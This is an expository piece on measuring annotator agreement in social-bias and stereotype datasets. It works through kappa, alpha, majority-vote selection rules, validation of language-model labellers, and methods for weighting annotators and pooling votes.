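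The kappa of 0.71 is more impressive than it looks, because only 1,181 sentences (2.4%) were biased. The annotators from the earlier example, who are right 90% of the time, would have a kappa of 0.14 at that prevalence. If the sentences used to calculate kappa had a similar mixture, the two experts must have flagged very few neutral sentences. Three experts then reviewed every label and resolved inconsistencies, so the kappas measure agreement before this correction.

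*Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society* (Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues, 2023) reports much lower agreement in New Zealand. Three annotators labelled 285 texts that GPT-2, an early language model, had generated by completing prompts such as "The Māori person worked as". The labels were positive, negative or neutral towards the person described, or unclear. The annotators were men aged 20 to 40 with at least a master's degree, and one was Māori. All three gave the same label to 96 texts (34%). They disagreed, for example, on a text that described a Pākehā (a non-Māori New Zealander) as "very nice" and then mentioned that the family had been in contact with the police since an unexplained incident.

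The 34% figure is not comparable with the 82.4% in Social Bias Frames, because it requires three people to agree instead of two. On each of the other 189 texts, at most one of the three pairs agreed, so raw pairwise agreement was between 34% and 56%, which is still low. Yogarajan and colleagues conclude that personal definitions of bias vary even among similar people. But the annotators had received only a short definition and two examples, and instructions like these did not improve agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Some of the machine-written texts also barely made sense. With better instructions and clearer texts, the same three men might have agreed much more often.

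### Relevance to a group in ISAAC

*The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher raw agreement on a simpler question. Software filtered 17 years of Reddit for posts about race, skin tone, sexuality, age, ability and body weight, and kept 527 million. Two trained raters then checked samples of the result. They judged whether a post was relevant to the social group, for instance whether "black" referred to race or to a chess piece, but not whether the post was biased.

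The raters agreed on 95.3% to 99.0% of posts, depending on the topic. Cohen's kappa was between 0.56 and 0.85 for five topics and exactly zero for age. Readers can work out the votes behind these figures from the published rates of irrelevant posts. Four topics had samples of 100 posts.

| Topic | Both raters said "irrelevant" | Only one did | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
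| Body weight | 3 | 1 | 99% | 0.85 |
| Ability | 3 | 3 | 97% | 0.65 |
| Sexuality | 2 | 3 | 97% | 0.56 |
| Age | 0 | 2 | 98% | 0.00 |

For age, one rater marked two posts irrelevant and the other marked none, which gives a kappa of zero. Hemmatian and colleagues call this kappa uninformative and say that the rarity of irrelevant posts artificially lowered it. They are right to set it aside for their purpose, because they wanted to know whether fewer than 10% of the posts were irrelevant, and the raters put the figure for age at 2% at most. However, the zero fairly describes the votes, since the sample gives no evidence that two raters would pick out the same irrelevant posts. The kappa of 0.85 for body weight is hardly better founded, as it is based on three posts.

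### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Telling a chess piece from a racial group is easier than deciding whether a joke about race is offensive, so these figures don't show that ISAAC's raters were better than the workers who labelled Social Bias Frames. Hemmatian and colleagues write that their raters' differences closely mirror the disagreement in Social Bias Frames, but ISAAC's raters disagreed on 20 of 700 posts, or 2.9%, while the earlier workers disagreed in 17.6% of comparisons.

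Agreement depends on the choice of text as much as on the question. Sap and colleagues sampled places where offensive posts are common, including three Reddit forums for offensive jokes, but they cite an estimate that less than 4% of online content is toxic. Under the simple model used earlier to show the effect of prevalence, workers who were 86% accurate would produce both the 76% raw agreement and the 0.51 alpha for offensiveness. The same workers would have an alpha of only about 0.14 on a collection in which 4% of posts were offensive. A different mixture of posts could therefore account for the gap between Sap and colleagues' average of 0.45 and the alpha of 0.22 in an earlier study of toxic language, which weakens their use of that study to defend their own figure.

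Annotators' training also differs between studies. ISAAC's raters discussed the instructions and worked through examples before they started. The film experts had a detailed guideline and a questionnaire, and the New Zealanders had a few lines of instructions. Klie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which more intensive training was associated with higher agreement. Researchers can also design their questions to be easier to agree on. Social Bias Frames used disagreement in pilot studies to help decide how many answers each question would offer. This is good practice, but it means a published score partly reflects how far the researchers adjusted the task to suit their annotators.

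### Language models as labellers

Researchers increasingly have a language model label the whole dataset and use people only to check a sample. They usually argue that the model can be trusted because it agrees with the human majority about as well as the humans agree with one another.

*How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) examined stereotypes about humans on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. GPT-5.1 labelled 17,343 candidate sentences, such as claims that humans are slow or crave attention. Three undergraduates who had never read Moltbook posts then labelled 280 items using the same instructions. Pairs of students agreed on whether a sentence expressed a stereotype 90.2% of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.60. GPT-5.1 matched the students' majority label 90.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63.

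Gunturi, Mun and colleagues (2026) looked for counter-stories, which are personal stories that challenge a stereotype, in *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* One example is an Asian user's reply to a post claiming that all Asians look the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled about 26,000 Reddit posts for racial stereotypes and 6,538 replies for counter-stories. Three people labelled 50 posts and 100 replies, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73 for stereotypes and 0.64 for counter-stories. Cohen's kappa between the model's labels and the majority label of the three people was 0.76 for stereotypes and 0.72 for counter-stories.

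In both studies the model seems to do as well as a person, or slightly better, partly because it was compared with a majority label, which contains fewer mistakes than one person's label and is therefore easier to match. If the students in the Moltbook study made independent errors, their 90.2% agreement implies that each was right about 95% of the time. The majority of three would have been right about 99% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two students are. A model as accurate as one student would then have matched the majority on 94% of items. GPT-5.1 matched it on 90%, which suggests that it was right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a student. The gap would be smaller if the students tended to make the same mistakes.

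Leaving out ties also favours the model. In the Moltbook study, three students labelled each stereotype as concerning morality, friendliness, competence, autonomy or something else, so all three could choose different answers. Xu and colleagues included such items when they measured agreement among the students, but dropped them when they scored GPT-5.1 because there was no majority label. Suppose all three students disagreed on ten of 100 items, and pairs of students agreed 80% of the time on the other 90. Their agreement over all 100 items would be 72%. A model that matched the majority on 76% of the 90 would appear to beat the students, although they did better on the same 90 items. The published figures for this question are 75.3% for the students and 75.6% for GPT-5.1, so dropping even a few ties could make the model look better than the students when it was slightly worse.

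A fairer test would measure the model's agreement with each annotator separately, across all items, and compare it with the agreement between pairs of annotators.

Oversampling positive items, those containing the stereotype or counter-story, can raise or lower kappa. Xu and colleagues say that their validation sample contained extra stereotypes, and that GPT-5.1 had found a stereotype in all but 50 of the 280 items. In the Reddit study, the model's raw agreement and kappa together imply that about half the validation items were positive, far more than in the full collection. The table shows estimated kappa for a sample with the same share of positive items as the full collection, assuming the same raw agreement.

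| Comparison | Raw agreement | Positive share in sample | Published kappa | Positive share in full collection | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other, stereotypes about humans | 90.2% | about 86% | 0.60 | 63% | 0.79 |
| Claude with the majority, racial stereotypes | 88% | about 50% | 0.76 | 14% | 0.50 |
| Claude with the majority, counter-stories | 86% | about 50% | 0.72 | 20% | 0.56 |

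The Moltbook candidates had already passed through a filter for sentences that sound like generalisations, so most of them were positive. Adding more positives made the sample less balanced and lowered kappa. Stereotypes were rare on Reddit, so balancing the sample raised kappa. Xu and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1 with Gemini-3-Pro. The two models agreed 90.2% of the time, the same rate as the students, but their kappa was 0.80, so the items must have been much more evenly split between positives and negatives.

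A sample with few items of one kind also gives little information about mistakes on that kind. Claude found stereotypes in 3,600 Reddit posts and none in about 22,000. If it wrongly flags 5% of posts that contain no stereotype, about 1,100 of the 3,600 are false alarms. In a validation sample with only 25 such posts, a 5% error rate would produce one mistake, or none. Gunturi and colleagues did check for the opposite error, and found that the model had missed counter-stories in only about 2% of roughly 100 randomly chosen replies. They also report precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, but precision is higher in a balanced sample than it would be in the full collection.

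With 50 posts, the 95% interval for Claude's kappa of 0.76 runs from about 0.58 to 0.94, so the study can't show whether Claude agreed with the majority better than people agreed with each other. Claude also agreed best with the human labels among several candidate models, and choosing the best model and reporting its score on the same labels tends to overstate its agreement slightly.

### Reviewers who flag different items

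*WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) is a Ukrainian test of stereotypes about veterans and internally displaced people. Each triplet contains a stereotype, a counter-stereotype and an unrelated sentence about the same group. A language model wrote the triplets, and people checked them. The dataset also has 240 multiple-choice questions.

Sixteen annotators reviewed the questions, with two annotators per question. When choosing the answer that the text supported, they had a raw agreement of 92.9% and an alpha of 0.89. When judging whether the question needed revision, they had a similar raw agreement of 92.5%, but the alpha was only 0.07 because 96% of those judgements were "accept", which made agreement by chance very likely.

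The same 16 annotators reviewed 1,059 triplets and flagged a problem in 9.4% of their reviews. Raw agreement was 83% and alpha was 0.03. Makovska and colleagues attribute the near-zero alpha to the uneven distribution of labels, and cite an AC1 of 0.80. They argue that the annotators were consistent, since the same people did so well at choosing answers.

The 83% agreement on flags makes them look more reliable than they are, because two people who each flagged a random 9.4% of triplets would agree just as often. The published figures imply that when one reviewer flagged a triplet, another reviewer of that triplet flagged it only about 12% of the time, barely more than the overall rate. The high alpha on answers shows that the annotators were paying attention, but choosing an answer is a different skill from spotting a poor counter-stereotype.

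Low agreement does less harm here than it would in a dataset of bias labels, because Makovska and colleagues used the flags only to find triplets that might need revision. Two proofreaders who catch different errors agree poorly, but both are useful. Makovska and colleagues eventually revised 284 of the 1,006 reviewed triplets that they released. Every revision changed the counter-stereotype, which was also the sentence that reviewers flagged most. However, they acknowledge that if reviewers seldom notice the same problem, acceptance by two reviewers is weak evidence that a triplet has no problems.

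A second round of review changed most of the procedure at once. In the first round, students reviewed triplets in a shared spreadsheet in return for scholarship hours. In the second, 34 unpaid volunteers used a purpose-built app that showed one triplet at a time in varying order, suggested breaks and warned people who answered in under three seconds. About one in ten of the triplets shown contained a planted error, and the app gave immediate feedback on these. The volunteers reviewed every triplet flagged in the first round and a sample of the others. They flagged a problem in 21% of their reviews, more than twice the earlier rate.

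The choice of triplets probably explains only a small part of this increase. Even among triplets that one reviewer had already flagged, a second reviewer using the first round's standards would have flagged only about 12%. The volunteers must therefore have been stricter, or the app must have made problems easier to notice, but the design can't separate the two. Any change in agreement between the rounds would be just as hard to interpret. To learn whether a new tool helps, a team should have some of the old annotators use it on a random sample of the old items.

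Annotators caught the planted errors in 80% of 109 reviews, so they could recognise a clear fault. This is only weak evidence that they would catch the real faults in machine-written counter-stereotypes, which are likely to be subtler than errors inserted to be found.

### Approved items with serious faults

Annotators can agree on an item that does not measure what the dataset is supposed to measure. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) showed how common this can be by examining four tests of stereotyping in language software, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose items crowd workers had written and other crowd workers had approved. Four of the researchers independently read items from all four tests, listed the faults they found, and used the list to label a random sample of 100 items from each test.

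The title refers to a StereoSet item meant to measure racial stereotypes. Its context is a remark about liking "Norweigan salmon" (sic), and the model must choose between an exchange student who stars in art shows and one who stars in football. The context is about a fish, Norwegian is a nationality, not a race, and neither sentence about the student relates to the context or to an obvious racial stereotype. A CrowS-Pairs item contrasts a Scottish horse with an American one. Another StereoSet item treats the statement that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim as a stereotype, although it is true.

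| Test | Free of all listed faults | Free of all but basic faults |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| StereoSet, choosing a word within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 0% | 9% |

The basic faults include typing errors, incomplete sentences and pairs that differ in more than one respect. The results would still be poor after allowing for sampling error, because with 100 items, a finding of 3% is compatible with a true share of up to about 8%.

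Approval and agreement failed to prevent this partly because a reviewer asked only whether a sentence expresses a stereotype has no reason to object that the paired sentence is a poor comparison. The same cue can also mislead every annotator. Suppose a dataset has 40 real stereotypes, 40 neutral sentences and 20 true statements about a nationality, and every annotator labels any generalisation about a nationality as a stereotype. They agree on all 100 items, so kappa is 1, but 20 of the 60 "stereotype" labels are wrong.

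More annotators would make the labels worse, because majority voting removes mistakes that people make separately but reinforces mistakes they share. If each of five annotators independently has a 90% chance of being misled by a true statement, the majority will mislabel it 99% of the time.

Annotators with similar backgrounds can also agree on a wrong label. In Social Bias Frames, 82% of the annotators were White, and annotators had to guess whether the writer of a post belonged to the minority group it mentioned. Those who did not recognise how a group jokes about itself could easily have agreed on the wrong answer.

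Experts can share a questionable reading too. In one of the film scripts that Singh and colleagues used, a man tells a woman she would make a great queen if she were not so stubborn. The dataset labels this as occupational bias against "administrative services", on the grounds that society expects queens to be flexible. Singh and colleagues list it among their difficult cases. Many readers would probably find the remark flirtatious, or perhaps sexist, before they saw a prejudice about an occupation.

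The audit by Blodgett and colleagues is also a set of human labels and depends on their judgement. They built their list of faults by looking for problems, and an item had to avoid every fault to count as clean. If there were 17 possible faults and each independently affected 15% of items, only 6% of items would be clean, although the average item would have fewer than three faults. Some of the listed faults also depend on how stereotyping is defined. An item about two groups with no oppressive relationship between them counts as faulty, but a psychologist who studies harmless stereotypes might want to keep it. Blodgett and colleagues accept that researchers can reasonably define stereotyping in different ways, and say they were checking whether each test had any clear definition at all.

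A different team would probably have arrived at different percentages, but it would be unlikely to have approved most of the items, because so many of the published examples are faulty on any definition. One, for instance, treats a racehorse as a member of a disadvantaged group. The audit is therefore strong evidence that crowd approval didn't make these tests valid, but weaker evidence of how many items are bad.

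Evidence that labels are valid has to come from outside the votes. Hemmatian and colleagues compared the number of posts in ISAAC with public events and found, for example, that posts about race were 219% above their usual level in June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd. This supports the claim that the posts concern race. However, the test is fairly easy to pass, since a crude keyword search would also have shown a jump, and it would not help validate a label such as "biased". To validate that label, a project could ask people from the group in question to judge a sample, or check whether the labels predict something they should, such as complaints from readers.

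### Common misuse of agreement scores

Klie and colleagues surveyed the use of such scores in dataset papers. Of the 591 publications they examined, 314 reported that people had labelled or checked the data. Most managed quality well, but Klie and colleagues rated the effort in 30% of the studies as subpar.

The most basic problem was that papers often reported an agreement score without interpreting it. A useful interpretation of the 0.17 in Social Bias Frames, for instance, would be that when one worker applied an in-group label, a second usually did not. Papers also seldom mentioned annotator training or pilot studies, so it is hard to tell whether a low score comes from the annotators, the instructions or the text.

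Some projects measure agreement on numerical ratings with a correlation coefficient, which Klie and colleagues consider controversial. Correlation measures whether two people's ratings rise and fall together. If one person rates the harm of every stereotype 40 points higher than another on a 100-point scale, their ratings correlate perfectly but never match. Gaps this large occur in WarBias, where the two severity ratings differed by at least 40 points for 19 of the 120 stereotypes. Klie and colleagues recommend the intraclass correlation, which is designed to measure agreement. It has several versions, so authors need to say which one they used.

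Samples were also often too small, both for calculating agreement and for estimating how many labels are wrong. Klie and colleagues strongly recommend estimating the error rate by inspecting part of the finished dataset. They cite an estimate that up to 30% of the labels are wrong in GoEmotions, a widely used dataset of emotions in Reddit comments. An inspection must cover enough items to be informative. If an inspector finds five errors in 100 items, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 11%. With 50 errors in 1,000 items, the range narrows to between 4% and 7%.

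Inspectors of social-bias text need to see the whole item, the definition of bias and the intended use of the dataset, as well as check each label against the guidelines. The Norwegian salmon item would probably pass an inspection that only looked for wrong labels, because its main faults lie in how the sentences fit together and what the item is supposed to measure.

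## How majority-vote selection rules work

Majority agreement on every item may mean very little. With two labels and an odd number of annotators, one label always gets more than half the votes, even if everyone chooses at random. How much a majority shows depends on the number of labels, the number of votes an item needs to be selected, and whether those votes must favour a particular label.

### Which items each rule keeps

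The most lenient rule keeps every item and gives it the majority label. Wang and colleagues found this method in more than a third of the datasets they surveyed. They point out that it assumes a correct label exists, that this label is worth finding, and that the annotators' consensus reflects it. In MuDAS, every comment had a majority label, even when the three annotators split two to one.

When annotators choose among three labels, some items have no majority. For *HateXplain* (2020), Mathew, Saha and colleagues had three crowd workers label each of 20,148 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. On 919 posts (4.6%), each worker chose a different label, and Mathew and colleagues left those posts out of their analysis. For *#MeTooMA* (2019), a dataset of tweets about the MeToo movement, the researchers decided such cases themselves. This keeps the item, but its label then reflects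 the researchers' view. Wang and colleagues also mention datasets in which ties go to the positive label, or in which that label has a special threshold.

Stereotype tests usually need a directional rule, which keeps an item only if enough annotators choose a particular label, such as "stereotype". This rule excludes a sentence that every annotator labels neutral, even though their agreement is perfect.

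Some projects require a supermajority. *BBQ* (2021) uses multiple-choice questions built from templates to test whether language models fall back on stereotypes. Its builders sampled four questions from each template, and four of five crowd workers had to choose the intended answer to each. If any question fell short, the builders edited the template and repeated the vote until it passed. Passing after several attempts is weaker evidence than passing at once, because each new vote is another chance to pass by luck. The builders therefore needed a separate check, and they held another vote on 300 questions from the finished dataset, in which the majority answer was correct 99.7% of the time.

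Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, required unanimity. Three native speakers read each of 26,020 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French or German. They chose between "no stereotype" and six stereotype labels, one positive and one negative for each of gender, race and religion. A post was kept only if all three chose the same stereotype label, which left 17,258 posts (66%). The other 34% includes any posts that all three labelled "no stereotype", so it is not a disagreement rate.

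A selection rule can also use unanimity to decide who labels an item rather than whether to keep it. In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) had three trained annotators label each of 20,000 comments from Reddit and the social network Gab. If the three did not all agree on whether a comment was sexist, experts chose the label and could overrule a two-to-one majority. For the type of sexism, two matching votes were enough to settle the label. No comment was dropped from the dataset because of disagreement.

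### How often random votes pass

A rule is only informative if careless votes would often fail it. Suppose n annotators each choose at random among k equally likely labels. The probability that a given label gets at least m votes is

P(at least m votes) = Σⱼ C(n, j) (1/k)ʲ (1 − 1/k)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from m to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j annotators out of n. With five annotators and three labels, a given label gets three or more votes with probability 51/243, or 21%. Only one label can have three of the five votes, so the probability that some label does is three times as high, 63%.

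The table gives these pass rates for six rules. It also shows the result of applying each rule to the ten sentences from the earlier Fleiss' kappa example, where five annotators had a kappa of 0.44.

| Votes needed out of five | Kept of the ten sentences | Random votes, two labels | Random votes, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for any label | 10 | 100% | 63% |
| 3 for "biased" | 5 | 50% | 21% |
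| 4 for any label | 8 | 38% | 14% |
| 4 for "biased" | 4 | 19% | 5% |
| 5 for any label | 4 | 6% | 1% |
| 5 for "biased" | 2 | 3% | 0.4% |

The same votes can therefore produce a dataset of either ten sentences or two, and a paper that mentions only "majority agreement" could be describing either of the first two rows.

Annotators of real datasets usually agree much more often than they would by choosing at random. If the HateXplain workers had chosen at random, 22% of posts would have had no majority, compared with the actual 4.6%. Under Sun's rule, random choices among seven options would have kept fewer than 2% of posts.

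Annotators who don't read carefully rarely pick each label equally often. A crowd worker checking sentences that someone else wrote as stereotypes may approve most of them by default. Suppose five workers each approve a random 80% of sentences. A rule requiring three approvals will keep 94% of the sentences, and one requiring four will keep 74%. A high pass rate is therefore poor evidence of careful checking, unless the project also mixed in items that should fail.

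Some papers report the average size of the majority instead of a pass rate. With five votes and two labels, the larger side has at least three votes, so the average can never be below 60%. Coin flips do better than this minimum. They split five to nothing in 2 of 32 cases, four to one in 10 and three to two in 20, so the average majority is

(2 × 100% + 10 × 80% + 20 × 60%) / 32 = 68.75%

An average majority of 70% may sound like solid agreement, but it is barely better than tossing coins.

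### How StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs chose their items

In *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) asked five workers other than the item's writer to classify each of an item's three continuations as a stereotype, an anti-stereotype or unrelated. They kept an item if at least three of the five agreed. Under this rule they kept 83% of items, which they took as a sign of "regularity in stereotypical views among the workers".

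Whether 83% is impressive depends on what chance would have produced. If validators had labelled every continuation at random, at least three of the five would have agreed on any one continuation 63% of the time, and on all three continuations 25% of the time. But the unrelated continuation is usually obvious. In one item, the context is about an Arab man and the unrelated continuation is about a dog that wants a walk. If all five validators had recognised the unrelated continuation and guessed which of the other two was the stereotype, they would have had only two possible answers. At least three would always have agreed, so every item would have passed.

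The published description leaves open whether the agreed classification also had to match the writer's. If it did, the rule is more demanding, and validators choosing at random would have passed half the items. Even then, an 83% pass rate would not require much agreement. Five validators who each sided with the writer 70% of the time would pass 84% of items. The pass rate would be about the same if about two thirds of the items were clear to everyone and validators chose at random on the rest.

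*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Fat people can never really be attractive" and the same sentence about thin people. Five validators labelled each sentence as a stereotype, an anti-stereotype or neither, and judged whether the pair differed only in the group. The researchers counted the writer as a sixth vote in favour and accepted a pair with at least three of the six votes, so the support of two validators could be enough. A majority also had to agree on the type of bias, such as religion or age. Of 2,000 pairs, 490 failed validation and two more had a technical fault, which left 1,508.

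Nangia and colleagues give the chance of passing as 23% without showing the calculation, but one possible calculation reproduces it. A validator can label the two sentences in nine ways, and three of these make the writer's choice the more stereotypical sentence. Half of random validators would also say that the pair differs only in the group, so each supports the writer with probability 3/9 × 1/2, or 1/6. At least two of five validators support the writer 19.6% of the time. A pair could also pass with its sentences swapped if three validators agreed on the opposite order, which happens 3.5% of the time. Adding these probabilities and subtracting a small overlap gives 23.0%. If the rule had required three votes from validators, only 7% of pairs would have passed by chance, so counting the writer's vote more than tripled the chance pass rate.

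The actual pass rate of about 75% is far above 23%, so the validators were clearly responding to the sentences. The filter is still lenient, because if all pairs had been equally good, validators who each approved only 46% of them would have produced the same pass rate. The published agreement of 80.9% on validity is too high for that to fully explain the result, and most accepted pairs probably received more than the minimum number of approvals.

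### The second vote on both datasets

Nangia and colleagues also held a new vote on both datasets. They sampled 100 finished items from each dataset, taking only fill-in-the-blank items from StereoSet, and asked five people to judge each item. An item counted as valid if a simple majority approved it.

| Dataset | Pass rate in the original validation | Valid in the new vote | Average majority in the new vote |
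|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 83% | 62% | 75.4% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 75% | 80% | 78.4% |

Every item in the sample had already passed once, yet more than a third of the StereoSet items and a fifth of the CrowS-Pairs items failed. The average majorities were also modest. StereoSet's was about a fifth of the way from the majority expected from coin flips to unanimity, and CrowS-Pairs' was about a third of the way. With 100 items from each dataset, the 95% intervals for the share of valid items are roughly 52% to 71% for StereoSet and 71% to 87% for CrowS-Pairs, so the difference between the datasets is probably real.

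Some failures are inevitable when researchers select items using noisy votes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explain this with two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. These have the same record as the rigged coins, but when flipped again they will land heads only about half the time. The original flips can't reveal the mistake because the coins were chosen for those results.

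Engstrom and colleagues found the same effect in a copy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The makers of the copy had chosen new photographs to match the originals on the share of annotators who accepted an image's label, estimated from about ten annotators per image. These estimates averaged 73% for the copy and 71% for the originals. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new annotators about each image, the averages were 80.7% for the copy and 85.2% for the originals. Image-recognition models had been 11.7 percentage points less accurate on the copy, and correcting for the selection effect left about 3.6 points of that gap unexplained.

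Stereotype sentences that pass one majority vote can fail a second, even if neither the sentences nor the annotators have become worse. Suppose 660 of 1,000 candidate sentences are clear stereotypes that always pass, and the other 340 each have a 50% chance of passing. The first vote keeps all 660 clear stereotypes and about 170 of the others, or 830 in total. In a second vote, about 85 of those 170 will fail, so only about 90% of the dataset will pass again.

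This effect is too small to explain StereoSet's 62%. If qᵢ is the probability that item i passes a vote, the first vote keeps a share of items equal to the average of qᵢ. The kept items then pass a second, identical vote at a rate of

(average of qᵢ²) / (average of qᵢ)

which is never lower than the original pass rate. Noise alone should therefore have left StereoSet with at least 83% valid items. The fill-in-the-blank items may have had a lower pass rate than the dataset as a whole, but it can't have been below about 70%, even if every item of the other kind passed.

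Something else must have changed, most likely the question. StereoSet's own validators could call a continuation a stereotype, an anti-stereotype or unrelated, so they had no good label for a sentence that made sense but wasn't a stereotype of any sort. Nangia and colleagues, who created CrowS-Pairs, reused the instructions they had written for it with minimal changes, and those instructions allowed the answer "neither". Reusing them may have favoured CrowS-Pairs, even if Nangia and colleagues meant to be fair. The new vote is good evidence that many StereoSet items don't meet the CrowS-Pairs definition of a valid item, but weaker evidence about how the two datasets compare on neutral terms.

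The 80% for CrowS-Pairs is above the original pass rate, even though the new vote required three outside approvals instead of two. But an item can still be flawed after a second crowd approves it, and Blodgett and colleagues later found faults in nearly all the items they sampled from both datasets.

### The reliability of a group

Fleiss' kappa describes how well individual annotators agree, but users of a dataset usually see only the majority label, which can be much more reliable. Suppose half of the sentences are biased and five annotators, whose mistakes are independent, each label 70% of sentences correctly. Their kappa is (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16, which is "slight" on the Landis and Koch scale. The majority is right when at least three of the five are right. If a is each annotator's accuracy, the probability of this is

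P(majority right) = Σⱼ C(5, j) aʲ (1 − a)⁵⁻ʲ, for j from 3 to 5

For a = 0.7, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168. They add up to 0.837, so the majority label is right 84% of the time.

A second group of five such annotators would produce its own majority labels. The last column of the table shows the kappa between the majority labels of two groups of the same size.

| Annotators in each group | Majority is right | Kappa between the two groups' majority labels |
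|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.45 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.64 |
| 15 | 95% | 0.81 |

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, define k-rater reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between repeated sets of labels, where each label combines k people's answers. They argue that papers which release combined labels but report only the agreement between individuals understate the reliability of their data.

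The most direct way to measure k-rater reliability is to repeat the labelling. Wong and Paritosh did so twice for WordSim-353, a list of 353 word pairs that people rate for similarity of meaning, with 13 ratings per pair each time. Krippendorff's alpha between single ratings was 0.574, while alpha between the averages of 13 ratings was 0.940. When the combined score is an average, the Spearman-Brown formula can predict this without a second round:

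Rₖ = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

Here R is the reliability of one person's ratings, and Rₖ is the reliability of the average rating from k people. For R = 0.574 and k = 13, the formula gives Rₖ = 0.946, very close to the measured value.

When the two labels are coded as 0 and 1, the share of annotators who chose "biased" is also an average, and Fleiss' kappa is almost the same as the single-rater reliability in the formula. For MuDAS, with three annotators and a kappa of 0.532, the predicted reliability of the share of "sexist" votes on each comment is 0.77. The formula doesn't apply to the majority label, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent that does. The table avoids this problem only because its calculations assume that annotators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes.

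*Collect, Measure, Repeat*, by Inel, Draws and Aroyo, reports a test on a subjective task. Fifteen crowd workers chose which people, places, events or organisations were relevant to short news videos, and the researchers repeated the task twice, at least three months apart. Agreement between individual workers was low, with an alpha of 0.25 to 0.44. But the share of workers who chose each item was very similar from one round to the next, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.91. For fifteen workers with these alphas, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.83 to 0.92. Some workers may have taken part more than once, which could have raised the correlations slightly.

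Group results can therefore be stable even when individual raters agree little, and a low kappa alone is not a good reason to discard a dataset with many votes per item. But most datasets of social-bias text have only three to five votes per item, so they benefit much less from combining votes. Stable results also require the second group of raters to resemble the first. Inel and colleagues also analysed the facial-expression judgements from the cross-replication study, which came from raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur, Budapest and an international pool. Most of the correlations between the pools' results were weak.

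Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both kappa, which describes the labelling process, and k-rater reliability, which describes the data people use. They leave open whether the Landis and Koch bands should apply to k-rater reliability. The bands would be even harder to interpret for that measure, because a project could move from "slight" to "almost perfect" just by adding more annotators of the same ability.

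### When annotators make the same mistakes

Voting corrects only the mistakes that most annotators don't share, so the gain in accuracy depends on how often annotators make the same mistakes. The table compares three groups of five annotators. Each group has an average accuracy of 70%, and half of the sentences are biased, but the mistakes are distributed differently in each group.

| How accurate each annotator is | Fleiss' kappa | Majority is right | Kappa between two such groups' majority labels |
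|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every sentence | 0.16 | 84% | 0.45 |
| 90% on half the sentences, 50% on the rest | 0.32 | 75% | 0.48 |
| 90% on three quarters, 10% on the rest | 0.64 | 75% | 0.97 |

In the last row, a quarter of the sentences mislead nearly everyone, like the true statements about a nationality in the earlier example. The annotators have "substantial" agreement, and a second group would reproduce their majority labels almost perfectly, yet a quarter of those labels are wrong. The annotators in the first row have a much lower kappa but a more accurate majority. Adding annotators would bring the first group's accuracy close to 100%, but the last group's would stay at 75%, because the same sentences would probably mislead the new annotators too.

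Votes alone can't show which row describes a dataset, but they can show whether disagreement is concentrated in particular places. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that 42.6% of the disagreement in HateXplain is between "hateful" and "offensive", compared with the third expected if disagreement were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels. This is consistent with annotators differing on how bad a post must be to count as hateful. If so, more votes would establish where most of the pool draws the line, which may be useful, but not whether the line is in the right place.

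The independence assumption is most plausible for questions with a clear answer. In the final check of BBQ, individual workers were right 95.7% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right 99.9% of the time. The observed figure was 99.7%, which is only one mistake in 300 questions. People have many more opportunities to make the same mistake when they judge whether a remark demeans women.

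### Giving accurate annotators more weight

A simple majority treats every annotator as equally good. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. Their majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than following the best annotator alone. If annotators' accuracies are known and their mistakes are independent, the best way to combine two equally common labels is to weight each vote by

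log[a / (1 − a)]

where a is that annotator's accuracy. An accuracy of 90% gives a weight of 2.20 and an accuracy of 60% gives 0.41, so the best annotator would outvote even five of the weaker ones.

A project rarely knows these accuracies, but it can estimate them from the pattern of agreement. In this example, the best annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, while the two weaker ones agree with each other on only 52%. The best annotator is the one they have in common. If r is twice the agreement between two people minus one, then

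(2a₁ − 1)² = r₁₂ r₁₃ / r₂₃ = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

which gives a₁ = 0.9, without anyone having looked up a correct label.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for estimating observers' error rates from medical records, where a patient's true answer may be unavailable. The calculation typically starts from the majority labels and estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

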